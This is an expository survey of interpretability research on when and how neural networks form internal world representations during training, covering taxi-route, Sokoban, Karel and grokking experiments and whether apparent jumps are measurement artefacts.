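Behavioural scores can be just as misleading early in training. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a taxi network scored 0.404 on the compression test after 200 updates, when 98% of its routes contained an illegal move. It passed so often because it accepted the same wrong continuations after both of the opening routes being compared. After 45,000 updates, when 87% of its routes were legal, it scored lower, at 0.329.

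### The map of cities settles early

Park followed the small networks as they learned to answer questions about the positions of cities. When a network trained on angle questions, its loss plateaued at first. The activations for different cities started in random positions, and those for nearby cities began to cluster during the plateau. The clusters then formed a map as the loss dropped and the answers became more accurate. The R² of the coordinate probe started to rise slightly before the accuracy did.

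The arrangement of the cities was essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, when the network had seen about 6.3 million lines, or six passes through its million different examples. After that, the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. Park found the same early settling in networks trained on distances and compass directions, although their maps had different shapes. The networks were still learning when their maps settled. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell in a straight line over the whole run, so it was still at about 85% of its maximum.

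Park doesn't establish what improved during the remaining 85% of training. The network may have become better at using the map, since computing an angle takes several more steps after locating three cities. It may also have corrected small errors in the cities' positions. The evidence that the map was fixed is mainly pictures of its main directions at six checkpoints, and an error of a few degrees would hardly be visible on a map of the world. So the overall layout settled early, but the exact positions may have kept changing.

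### Legal moves first, exact location later

Beckmann and colleagues measured their retrained copy of the smaller taxi network at twelve checkpoints over 300,000 updates. The table shows seven of them. "Legal moves" is the share of intersections where the researchers could read the full set of legal moves from the network's average activations at that intersection. The goal compass encodes the direction to the destination, and an error of 90° is chance level.

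| Updates | Legal moves | Median error of the goal compass | Average accuracy in locating the taxi | Intersections located with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection predicted by probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 3% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 27% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 51% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| 3,000 | 98.0% | 20.5° | 71% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
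| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 89% | 71.1% | 59.4% |
| 30,000 | 99.3% | 18.6° | 98% | 95.1% | 72.4% |
| 200,000 | 98.9% | 18.5° | 100% | 99.3% | 81.0% |

After 3,000 updates, or 1% of the run, the network's representation of legal moves and its goal compass were almost as accurate as they would ever be. Its representation of exact location took about ten times as long to become reliable, and its representation of the streets was still improving when training ended.

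Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network first groups intersections by the moves they allow and then learns to tell them apart within each group. Manhattan's intersections fall into 104 groups, each with a different set of legal moves. After 200 updates, 45% of intersections had a direction in the activations that was closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. This share rose to 87% after 1,500 updates and 98% after 10,000. Individual intersections also moved apart over this period, with the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour growing from 12° after 200 updates to 25° after 1,500 and 39° after 10,000. By the end of training, the angle had reached 46° and the share of intersections closest to their own group's average had fallen to 89%.

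Next-token prediction favors learning in this order. On a random walk, a network can avoid most bad predictions if it knows which turns are legal. Confusing two intersections with the same legal turns doesn't hurt its next prediction, but it matters one or more moves later, when the two intersections lead to different places.

The gap between legal moves and location is partly due to how the researchers measured them. They read legal moves from activations averaged over many visits to an intersection, which cancels much of the noise, but had to identify location from the activations at a single moment. The network couldn't always use the information in the averages. After 1,500 updates, the averages gave the right legal moves for 87% of intersections, yet only 3.3% of the network's routes in the map test were free of illegal moves. The researchers also chose which layers to probe based on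 the finished network and used those layers at every checkpoint. Testing legal moves at single moments, with the best layer for each checkpoint, would show how much of the gap remains.

The network learned its method of tracking the taxi's position before the method worked well. The finished network updates the position from its record of earlier positions instead of working it out again from the list of moves. After 700 training updates, the researchers could locate the taxi only 27% of the time, but the network was already relying on earlier positions. Erasing the record of them cut this figure to 3%, while erasing an equal amount of unrelated information made no difference.

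The network's representation of location was nearly complete by 30,000 updates. Between then and the end of training, the share of intersections where most position edits worked still rose from 66.7% to 88.1%, and the street probes' accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6%.

A second test of the streets gave the opposite result. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move and checked whether the correct next intersection was among the five whose signals grew most. Success fell from 59.3% at 30,000 updates to 32.2% at 300,000. They give this apparent forgetting less weight than the probe results, because the insertion test supplies only one earlier position and the network normally draws on several.

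### Plans in a Sokoban-playing agent

The same method works on networks trained by trial and error. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban over 250 million moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

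The researchers looked for the agent's plans, because it sees the whole board and has no hidden position to work out. For every square, they trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would step onto it again, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Both sets of probes did far better than probes that received only the board.

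Editing the plans changed what the agent did. In levels with a short and a long path, edits to the last layer made the agent take the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. When the agent had to choose between two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million and trained new probes at each. Another reason not to reuse old probes was that the correct label for a square depends on what the agent does next, and the agent's behavior changes during training.

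The plans became readable mostly within those 50 million moves, and much of the improvement came early. The probes still scored somewhat lower than in the finished agent, so the plans must have improved a little more during the remaining 200 million moves, though the checkpoints can't show when.

The scores may rise partly because the agent becomes more predictable, not only because its plans improve. Early in training, the agent wanders around the board, so even a perfect probe would have trouble predicting what it will do. A skilled agent behaves more regularly. Comparing the score at each checkpoint with that of a probe given only the board would help to separate these two effects.

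### Three phases in models trained on web text

With the published checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia, researchers can follow much larger models too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how widely the activations spread out during training. They gave each checkpoint a set of texts and recorded the activations at the last token of each. One of their measures, RankMe, is

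RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the activations' variance along their *i*-th main direction. RankMe is roughly the number of directions in use. It is 2 if two directions each account for half of the variance, and 1.38 if one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%.

The loss fell steadily, but the geometry went through three phases:

- **Warmup:** while the learning rate is still rising, the activations collapse onto a few directions. The model's output at this stage is repetitive and ignores the context.
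- **Expansion:** the number of directions in use grows two- to threefold. The model's predictions increasingly match how often short phrases occur in the training text.
- **Compression:** the variance becomes concentrated in the leading directions again. Accuracy on factual questions improves most in this phase, while the match with short phrases levels off or declines slightly.

These phases appeared in both model families, at sizes from under 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, and in the middle layers as well as the last. OLMo-2 7B seemed to go through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

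These measures can't show whether a model represents a world state. RankMe depends only on the overall spread of the activations, not on which input produced which activations. If a model swapped the positions of Paris and Tokyo, or even shuffled every city on the map, its RankMe would be the same.

A map could also form without much effect on the overall spread, since it needs only two directions out of thousands. The directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the most informative. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the ten leading directions from OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 15.5%.

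Researchers can apply a similar count to a world state by first grouping the activations by the true state. Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations for each Manhattan intersection, then counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variation between intersections. The count rose from 1 after 50 updates to 76 after 1,500 and 204 at the end of training. This growth shows that the network was separating the intersections, which RankMe alone could not show.

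### Has anyone followed a world state in a language model?

Very few studies have tracked anything close to a world state through the training of a web-trained model. Gurnee and Tegmark probed finished models for coordinates, and no published study seems to have repeated this across training checkpoints.

Research on stories has a similar gap. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested whether models know where an object is after characters have moved it. Accuracy rose from 53.5% in the smallest Pythia model to 89.6% in the largest, but the study tested only fully trained models and judged them by their answers. Drożdż and Heilbron also point out that an influential earlier probing result came mostly from trivial cases.

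*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) presents evidence that models work out where things are by searching the whole text in parallel when producing the answer, rather than updating a record step by step. A probe may therefore have no running record to find.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) is the most detailed checkpoint study of this kind. Zhou gave ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B short lists of facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about one of the people. Zhou then measured how the activations changed when the question switched from one person to the other, and whether this change depended on the order of the facts.

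If the model represents the question by the person's name, reversing the order of the facts should make no difference, and the two changes should have a cosine similarity of 1. If it represents the answer's position in the list, the change should reverse, giving a similarity of −1. The similarity fell from 0.98 after 5 billion tokens of training to 0.25 after 17 billion and −0.61 after 42 billion, and ended at −0.78. The model therefore switched from names to list positions within about the first 1% of its training.

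The layers where changing this representation affected the model's answer kept shifting until the end of training. Zhou tried to make the model answer with a different fact by adding the average change in activations from other lists. In one middle layer, this succeeded 50.1% of the time after 210 billion tokens, 14.6% after 3.9 trillion and 33.1% in the released model. The order of the facts was still clearly readable in a nearby layer throughout, so the model hadn't lost the information, although a researcher who tested only the one layer could easily have concluded that it had.

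However, a sentence's place in a list is a property of the text, not of the situation the text describes. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) comes closer to studying a world state, with probes that read the relations between entities, including those in metro maps. The probes became more accurate as OLMo-7B trained, but they read metro maps less accurately than the other structures and only began to do so later in training.

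Several other studies track knowledge through training, but not world states. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) used 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B from the first 838 billion tokens, plus the finished model. On questions answered with a name, the model ranked the right name among its top candidates fairly early but took longer to rank it first. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested when a model learns to use the same fact in different tasks, but judged this from the model's answers. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) examined Pythia-12B's activations at 25 checkpoints, using exam questions from 57 subjects.

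*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a pattern like the one in the taxi network. It tracks six moral concepts through 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The directions for these concepts were almost unrelated before training, moved closer together within the first 2,000 to 5,000 steps, then slowly separated again. Their basic arrangement was stable by about step 2,000, but probe accuracy kept improving until about step 25,000.

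### Which patterns hold across experiments?

The most consistent pattern is that world representations form early in training and are then refined for a long time. This happens in the city maps, the taxi network and the Sokoban agent, which differ in their worlds, their designs and, in the agent's case, the kind of training. The city maps and the taxi network are also similar in what settles early. The angles between the taxi network's intersections hardly changed after 30,000 updates, although edits to its position kept working better.

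A figure such as "the first 15%" of training depends on when the researchers decided to stop. The taxi network could reliably locate 95% of intersections after 10% of its run, but the released version of the same network trained on about 45% more tokens. The same point would come about 7% of the way through that longer run.

Coarse representations formed before fine ones in both the city and taxi networks. The city network first grouped places that are near each other, while the taxi network mainly grouped places with the same legal moves, and distance mattered less. Networks may first group states that call for similar predictions, which would explain both results. Swapping a city for its neighbour usually changes an angle only slightly, and swapping two intersections with the same legal turns leaves the next legal turns unchanged. This would also explain why Othello networks tend to confuse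 boards that allow the same moves.

Part of this order is unavoidable because an intersection's exact location determines its legal moves, so a good enough probe could never find the location before the legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues avoided some of this circularity by reading the legal moves through the network's own output weights, without training a probe. Zhou's result doesn't fit the pattern, because the model replaced names with positions in the list rather than refining one into the other.

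Other details each rest on a single run. The finding that the goal compass matures before exact location comes from only one taxi network, with one set of random starting weights. The Sokoban checkpoints come from one agent, and Zhou's from one OLMo model. These experiments are worth repeating because even city networks trained on the same tasks differed greatly in how useful their maps were. The three phases in OLMo and Pythia have been reproduced far more widely, but they are the least informative about world states.

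## Do world representations form abruptly or gradually?

The available measurements suggest that world representations form gradually, although this can happen within a small part of a long training run. Reports of a sudden change often rely on a score that counts only complete successes, or on checkpoints too far apart to distinguish a jump from a rapid but gradual change. The best-known of these reports is about a language model trained on robot programs.

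### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter model on programs in Karel, a teaching language. A Karel program steers a robot around an 8×8 grid that contains obstacles and markers. The programs used only five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. They had no loops or conditions, so each command led to exactly one new state.

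Each of the 500,000 training examples contains five random starting grids, the five grids that a program turns them into, and then the program, which is a random list of six to ten commands. The examples omit the intermediate grids. The model is trained to predict the next token, and tracking the robot after each command could help it do so.

To test the model, Jin and Rinard gave it 10,000 new sets of grids and had it write the programs. They counted a program as correct only if it produced the right final grid from all five starting grids. Jin and Rinard divided training into three phases, which they call babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition.

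| Share of training | Programs the model writes | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50% | Often highly repetitive | About 10% |
| 50 to 75% | Increasingly varied | Rises from 10% to 25% |
| 75 to 100% | About as varied as before | Rises from 25% to 92.4% |

About every 5% of training, they also recorded the model's activations as it wrote programs. They trained probes to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it was facing an obstacle. A probe's score is the geometric mean of its three accuracies. By the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%.

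The largest probe decoded the robot's direction correctly 87 to 89% of the time after each of the first five commands. The model can't simply have memorized these states from its training text, because every training program had at least six commands and the text never included the result of running only the first few.

### Changing what the commands mean

As with the Othello probes, some of the score could come from the probe rather than the model. The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe could learn to carry out the commands itself.

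To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations the same but changed what the commands mean. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would go under the new meanings. The new states should be as easy to read as the real ones if the activations contain only a list of commands, but harder to read if the activations contain the robot's real state.

One version, "flip", swaps left and right. The other, "adversarial", changes all five commands, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". With the real meanings, the robot ends up one square east, facing east. With the flipped meanings, it is one square west, facing west. With the adversarial meanings, it is one square north, facing west.

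| Probe | Real meanings | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the real meanings, which is evidence that the model represents at least some of the robot's real state. It is harder to say how much, because the flipped path is a mirror image of the real one unless an obstacle gets in the way. A probe could therefore do well with the flipped meanings by reading the real state and reversing it, and the gap between the real and flipped results would then understate how much of the real state the model represents.

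The adversarial gap may be too large. Four of the five adversarial commands turn the robot, compared with two of the five real ones, so the robot turns about twice as often in a random program. This makes its direction harder to work out, even from a perfect list of commands.

### Was there a transition?

Jin and Rinard call the rise in probe scores a "phase transition", a term from physics for changes such as water freezing. But they saved a snapshot only every 4,000 updates, so a change that took ten updates would look the same as one that took 4,000.

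The early scores are also hard to interpret. About 20% of the way through training, the model answered every test with the same program, which made the robot pick up a marker nine times. The robot never moved, so its state was easy to predict. Scores fell to their lowest point in the middle phase, as the programs became more varied, and then rose. Some of that drop occurred because the robot's state became harder to predict, not because the model's representations changed.

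The control with flipped meanings removes most of this problem, because a probe can learn either set of meanings when the programs are trivial. The gap between the real and flipped scores was close to zero during the babbling phase and became clearly positive only around the last phase. This is evidence that the representation formed late in the run, but not that it formed suddenly. Jin and Rinard describe the later rise in probe scores as steady.

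They also found that the linear probe's score closely followed the share of correct programs over the second half of training (R² = 0.90). Two quantities that both rise over about ten snapshots will often correlate strongly, whether each rises gradually or abruptly.

Perplexity gives better evidence of a sudden change. It is a continuous measure of how well the model predicts the tokens of the original programs, with lower values meaning better predictions. Perplexity levelled off about 20% of the way through training, then began to fall sharply around the halfway point, so something seems to have changed then. But perplexity kept falling at the same rate during the last phase, while the share of correct programs rose sharply.

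The way Jin and Rinard count correct programs could explain much of that difference. The test programs had one to ten commands. Suppose a program has six and is correct only if the model gets every command right. If the model gets each command right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the program is correct with probability *p*⁶. Then 10% correct programs corresponds to 68% correct commands, 25% to 79%, and 92.4% to 99%. Accuracy on single commands would have risen by 11 points in the middle phase and 20 in the last, which are much closer than the 15- and 67-point rises in correct programs. This is only a rough estimate, since errors aren't independent and different programs can produce the same final grids.

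All of this comes from a single training run. The learning rate fell almost to zero by the end, which can by itself improve a model's predictions.

### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. If a task requires *L* correct tokens and each is correct with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect answer is roughly

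P(all correct) ≈ pᴸ

A smooth rise in *p* can then look like a jump. The same can happen over training time and with world representations. The table shows how often a probe would classify all 64 squares of a board correctly if its errors were independent across squares.

| Accuracy per square | Average number of wrong squares | Boards with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.4 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 3.2 | 4% |
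| 99% | 0.64 | 53% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% |

If the accuracy per square rises steadily from 90% to 99.9%, the share of perfect boards barely changes for the first half of the rise, then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 90% accuracy per square, about nine in ten tests of 100 boards would contain no perfect board, so the network would seem to have no ability.

Errors on a real board tend to cluster. In Othello, a network that misses one flip may get a whole line of discs wrong. More boards would then be perfect than the table suggests, and the curve would be less steep. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that their independence assumption is false, but it still reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

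Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by asking GPT-3 models of different sizes to add four-digit numbers. The share of perfect answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two scores, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. They also created a jump in networks that compress and restore images. The networks' average error fell smoothly with size, but the number of images with an error below a cutoff jumped.

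Some tests of world states are scored just as strictly. Walker and Lyons's chess benchmark counts a position as correct only if all 75 of its parts are right. On human games, the score rose from 27% to 74% between the two smallest transformers. If errors were independent, accuracy on a single part would only have to rise from about 98.3% to 99.6% to produce that increase.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that every jump is an illusion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes sharp changes that remain under a continuous measure. In the experiment with invented biographies in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, for example, the jumps also appeared in the loss on unseen text. But those jumps appeared between models that differed in size or in the share of biographies in their data, not during the training of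 a single model.

### How an average can hide jumps

Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose a network learns the 64 squares of a board one at a time, with each going from unreadable to perfectly readable in a single update. If it learns one square every 1,000 updates, the average accuracy across the squares will climb slowly over 64,000 updates.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) describes networks trained on many separate puzzles. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, while the overall loss fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The paper suggests that the smooth improvement of language models could be the sum of many such drops.

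Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden jumps of this kind. They trained a small network to add three-digit numbers and measured its loss on each digit of the answer every 20 updates. When they grouped digits with similar loss curves, the groups largely matched the digits' positions (hundreds, tens and so on). But they couldn't find a group for carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the previous column.

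To find it, they split each change in the loss according to the directions in which the network's weights had moved. For a small update, the change is approximately

ΔL ≈ Σ_b (b · ∇L)(b · Δθ)

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and each *b* is one direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Each term is the part of the improvement that comes from moving in one direction, so a digit that depends on several skills gets several curves instead of one.

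With these curves, 97% of the examples in the purest group involved carrying, compared with 51% with ordinary loss curves. About 36% of the groups changed suddenly after the overall loss had flattened, while none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did. The method also detected sudden changes in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, including one in predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

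A sudden change in one direction doesn't necessarily mean the network suddenly got better at the skill, because movement in another direction can cancel it out. So Kangaslahti and colleagues show that a smooth loss can hide abrupt changes in its parts, but they don't show that each part corresponds to an ability that appeared abruptly.

### Did the taxi network learn each intersection suddenly?

In the taxi network, the share of intersections that researchers could locate reliably followed a smooth S-shaped curve during training. The curve could be smooth because it averages over thousands of intersections that each became readable suddenly, but at different times. *World Modeling in Transformers* reports two cutoffs for the same checkpoints, so readers can check this explanation.

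| Updates | Located correctly at least 50% of the time | Located correctly at least 90% of the time | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 20.4% | 3.8% | 16.6% |
| 1,500 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 34.7% |
| 3,000 | 80.4% | 21.8% | 58.6% |
| 5,000 | 96.6% | 40.4% | 56.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 71.1% | 28.5% |
| 30,000 | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.9% |

More than half of the intersections were between unreadable and readable after both 3,000 and 5,000 updates. Almost none would ever have been in between if each had gone straight from unreadable to readable. Half of the intersections had passed the 50% mark by roughly 1,800 updates and the 90% mark by roughly 6,600. This is good evidence that the network learned individual intersections gradually, although it might still have learned particular routes through an intersection suddenly.

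The table also shows how much the cutoff can affect when a world representation appears to form. After 3,000 updates, the network represented most of Manhattan by one cutoff and about a fifth of it by the other.

How abrupt the rise looks also depends on the graph's horizontal axis. The checkpoints are close together early in training and far apart later, which suits a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the number of updates. On that axis, the rise looks like a gentle S. If updates were evenly spaced, it would look almost vertical, because the share above the 90% mark went from 4% to 71% within about 3% of the run. Both graphs are accurate, so "abrupt" has to be relative to something, such as the length of the run or the number of updates the change took.

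### What would show a real jump?

A convincing test would need a continuous measure, such as the probability a probe assigns to the correct state. Even accuracy on a single square isn't fully continuous, because an answer switches from wrong to right when the correct label becomes the most probable. Accuracy also has a ceiling, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) argues that a probe's accuracy can't measure changes that continue after it levels off, so the end of a rise can look more abrupt than it is.

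Distinguishing an abrupt change from a gradual one would require closely spaced checkpoints around the change. If a rise happens within one interval when checkpoints are 4,000 updates apart, saving them every 400 or 40 updates would show whether it still fits within one interval, as a real jump would, or spreads over several because it is gradual.

Researchers also need several training runs with different random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many networks of each size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group. Performance seemed either to jump with size or to improve smoothly, depending on which seeds the researchers selected. Researchers studying training time should plot each run separately, because averaging runs that jump at different times would hide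 the jumps.

Finally, researchers would have to track how a model represents individual features of the world, such as one square or one intersection, because an overall score may not show when each representation changed.

Recent experiments meet some of these conditions, mostly outside the study of world states. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer network to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Its loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. The loss is continuous, so the way they scored answers didn't create this jump. (The city network's loss also had a plateau before it dropped.)

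Even a real jump in the loss can come from a gradual change inside the network. To add two numbers, the network has to give weight to the right places in the list, and the share of weight on those places was already growing during the plateau. The plateau became shorter when the researchers increased this weight during training, and longer when they reduced it.

The network's answers were also highly repetitive during the plateau, and Gopalani and Hu saw similar repetition early in the training of Pythia and OLMo. Jin and Rinard's babbling phase may be another case, though it lasted half the run.

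In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve features of language, such as parts of speech, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Probe scores usually rose steadily. The researchers also measured how sensitive the model's loss was to the directions that encode each feature. This sensitivity often peaked and then fell, and for some features it rose again. Probe scores can therefore rise steadily even when the way training acts on a feature changes unevenly. However, the number of updates roughly doubled from each checkpoint to the next, so a jump late in training could easily fall between two checkpoints. The researchers used three seeds for their probes, but only one training run of each model.

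*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines 154 checkpoints from each of nine runs of a very small Pythia model to study how it distinguishes the meanings of ambiguous words. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks individual features as they appear, persist or vanish, but compares only a few checkpoints, chosen because the model seemed to change around them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous measures, which makes it harder to explain all jumps as artefacts of scoring.

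No published study of a world state seems to meet all four conditions. The taxi network comes closest on single features, but its results come from one seed and twelve checkpoints. Repeating Jin and Rinard's experiment would take fairly little compute. Their run took about eight days on a single graphics processor, so five runs would take about 40 days of processor time, plus the time to train the probes. A new study could save many more checkpoints around the halfway point, where perplexity began to fall, and plot the robot's direction, position and obstacles separately. There is reason to expect different curves, because even at the end of training the largest probe correctly identified the robot's direction 75% of the time after eight commands, but its position only 63%.

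## Do world representations form before the behaviour that depends on them?

In some networks, the information a task needs builds up well before performance improves. The clearest examples come from arithmetic and image generation. But in the few networks where researchers have tracked the representation of a world state during training, it forms only slightly before the behaviour that depends on it, or it is hard to tell whether it forms first.

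Checkpoints could show three orders. If the representation forms first, some checkpoints will have a probe score well above the untrained baseline while behaviour is still at chance. If the two form together, the probe score and task performance will rise between the same checkpoints. If behaviour comes first, the network will do the task well while the probe score is still no better than the untrained baseline. That last result would also mean that the behaviour didn't depend on the representation at that stage, because the network hadn't formed it yet.

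### Delayed generalization in modular arithmetic

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon memorized the training pairs but failed on the others until around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), when its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

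The finished network adds by rotation. It places each number *a* and *b* on a circle, combines the two angles, and scores each possible answer *c* by

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

The score is highest when *c* is the correct remainder. On a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Wrong answers that score high on one circle tend to score low on another.

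Knowing this method, the researchers could measure its progress without a probe. They removed the five frequencies from the output of earlier checkpoints and measured the loss on the training pairs. This should barely change the loss of a network that relies on memory but should raise the loss of one that relies on rotation. The increase in loss grew steadily from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000.

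So the rotation method was forming for about 8,000 epochs before the test answers improved. The delay was partly because the memorized solution was still affecting the output. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies, the loss began to fall earlier than the ordinary test loss. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes a related effect in networks that memorize wrong labels, where a linear probe on the hidden layers can still recover some ability to generalize.

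This lead was visible only in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the run live would not have known which five frequencies to look for.

Forming before the behaviour also doesn't prove that the structure is necessary for it. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) tested this by training a similar network with a second goal that pulled together the activations of pairs in the same group. When the pairs in each group shared the same value of *a + b*, 22 of 30 runs generalized within 50,000 epochs. With groups based on *a − b*, which need the same circles, 14 of 15 runs did, and with random groups, none of 20 did.

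This supports the idea that the network needs the circles, but random groups can only be memorized, so they may have blocked learning in other ways. All ten runs without the extra goal generalized, so grouping by the correct answer made success less certain, although the fastest run with that grouping took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 from the same starting point without the extra goal. Howe reports that structure formed before generalization in all 95 runs, but only 51 generalized, so the order can be checked only in those.

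The long delay also depends on having little training data. With enough data, the training and test losses in Nanda and colleagues' experiment fell together. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) reports the same result for networks that read a number and write the next one in its Collatz sequence (half the number if it is even, three times the number plus one if it is odd). In base 8, the long delay appeared only with fewer than about four to eight thousand different training examples. Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games, so there is little reason to expect its world representation to form ahead of its behaviour in this way.

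### Images that ordinary prompts can't yet produce

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a shorter delay between representation and behaviour in image generators. They trained networks on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which were absent from the training data. A separate classifier judged the size and colour of the generated circles.

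With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced the intended image nearly every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. The researchers could also get the image by adding or subtracting the directions for colour and size in the network's activations, or by asking for a stronger blue than they wanted. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, roughly 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts worked in the runs that eventually responded to them.

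The experimenters' intervention failed at earlier checkpoints, so it can't have supplied the whole ability. To find out what was missing, they took the part of the finished network that processes the prompt and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. The network could apparently already draw small blue circles, but had not yet learned to connect the prompt to that ability.

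In a model trained on photographs of faces, editing the activations produced women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training data, from about 500,000 training steps onward. Ordinary prompts still didn't produce them after two million steps.

### Correct answers that a probe can read early

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports that representations formed before the behaviour on all eight tasks tested, which range from copying digits to multiplication. Billa trained networks of six sizes and counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. At the last checkpoint before a task was learned, a linear probe for the correct output was often much more accurate than the network's own answers. In the smallest network, for example, the probe scored 75% on two-digit addition and the network scored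 43%.

The probe's score counts each correct digit, while the network's score counts only fully correct answers. If errors were independent, 75% accuracy per digit would give 56% correct answers on two-digit sums and 42% on three-digit sums, the two lengths possible when adding two-digit numbers. The probe may therefore have had little or no lead on addition.

Copying is harder to explain this way. The probe's 81% accuracy per digit would give about 35% correct five-digit answers, but the network got none right. The network passed 50% at the next checkpoint, 100 steps later, so the comparison shows a gap just before the network succeeded but doesn't show how long the probe had been ahead. Billa also notes that a probe can score highly on some tasks, such as comparing two numbers, even when the network has random weights.

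Billa reports the longest lead for RankMe, the count of directions in use. In Pythia-2.8B, RankMe on a set of logic puzzles fell to a minimum by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the model began to solve a fair share of the puzzles. But RankMe dipped early like this on every task, so the size of the lead mostly reflects how late the model learned the skill.

The order can also depend on how researchers measure behaviour. The probability the networks gave to correct answers reached the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. For the hard tasks in the 85-million-parameter network, the dip in RankMe came before the behaviour in 89% of cases when behaviour was measured by accuracy, but in only 22% when it was measured by this midpoint.

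Gomezjurado Gonzalez used stricter baselines. The table shows how well a probe could read two properties from a base-8 Collatz network that generalized near step 44,000.

| | Remainder after dividing the input by 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input digits alone | 100% | 60.7% |
| Network with random weights | 100% | 85.2% |
| After 2,000 steps | 100% | 93.9% |
| After 160,000 steps | 100% | 99.5% |

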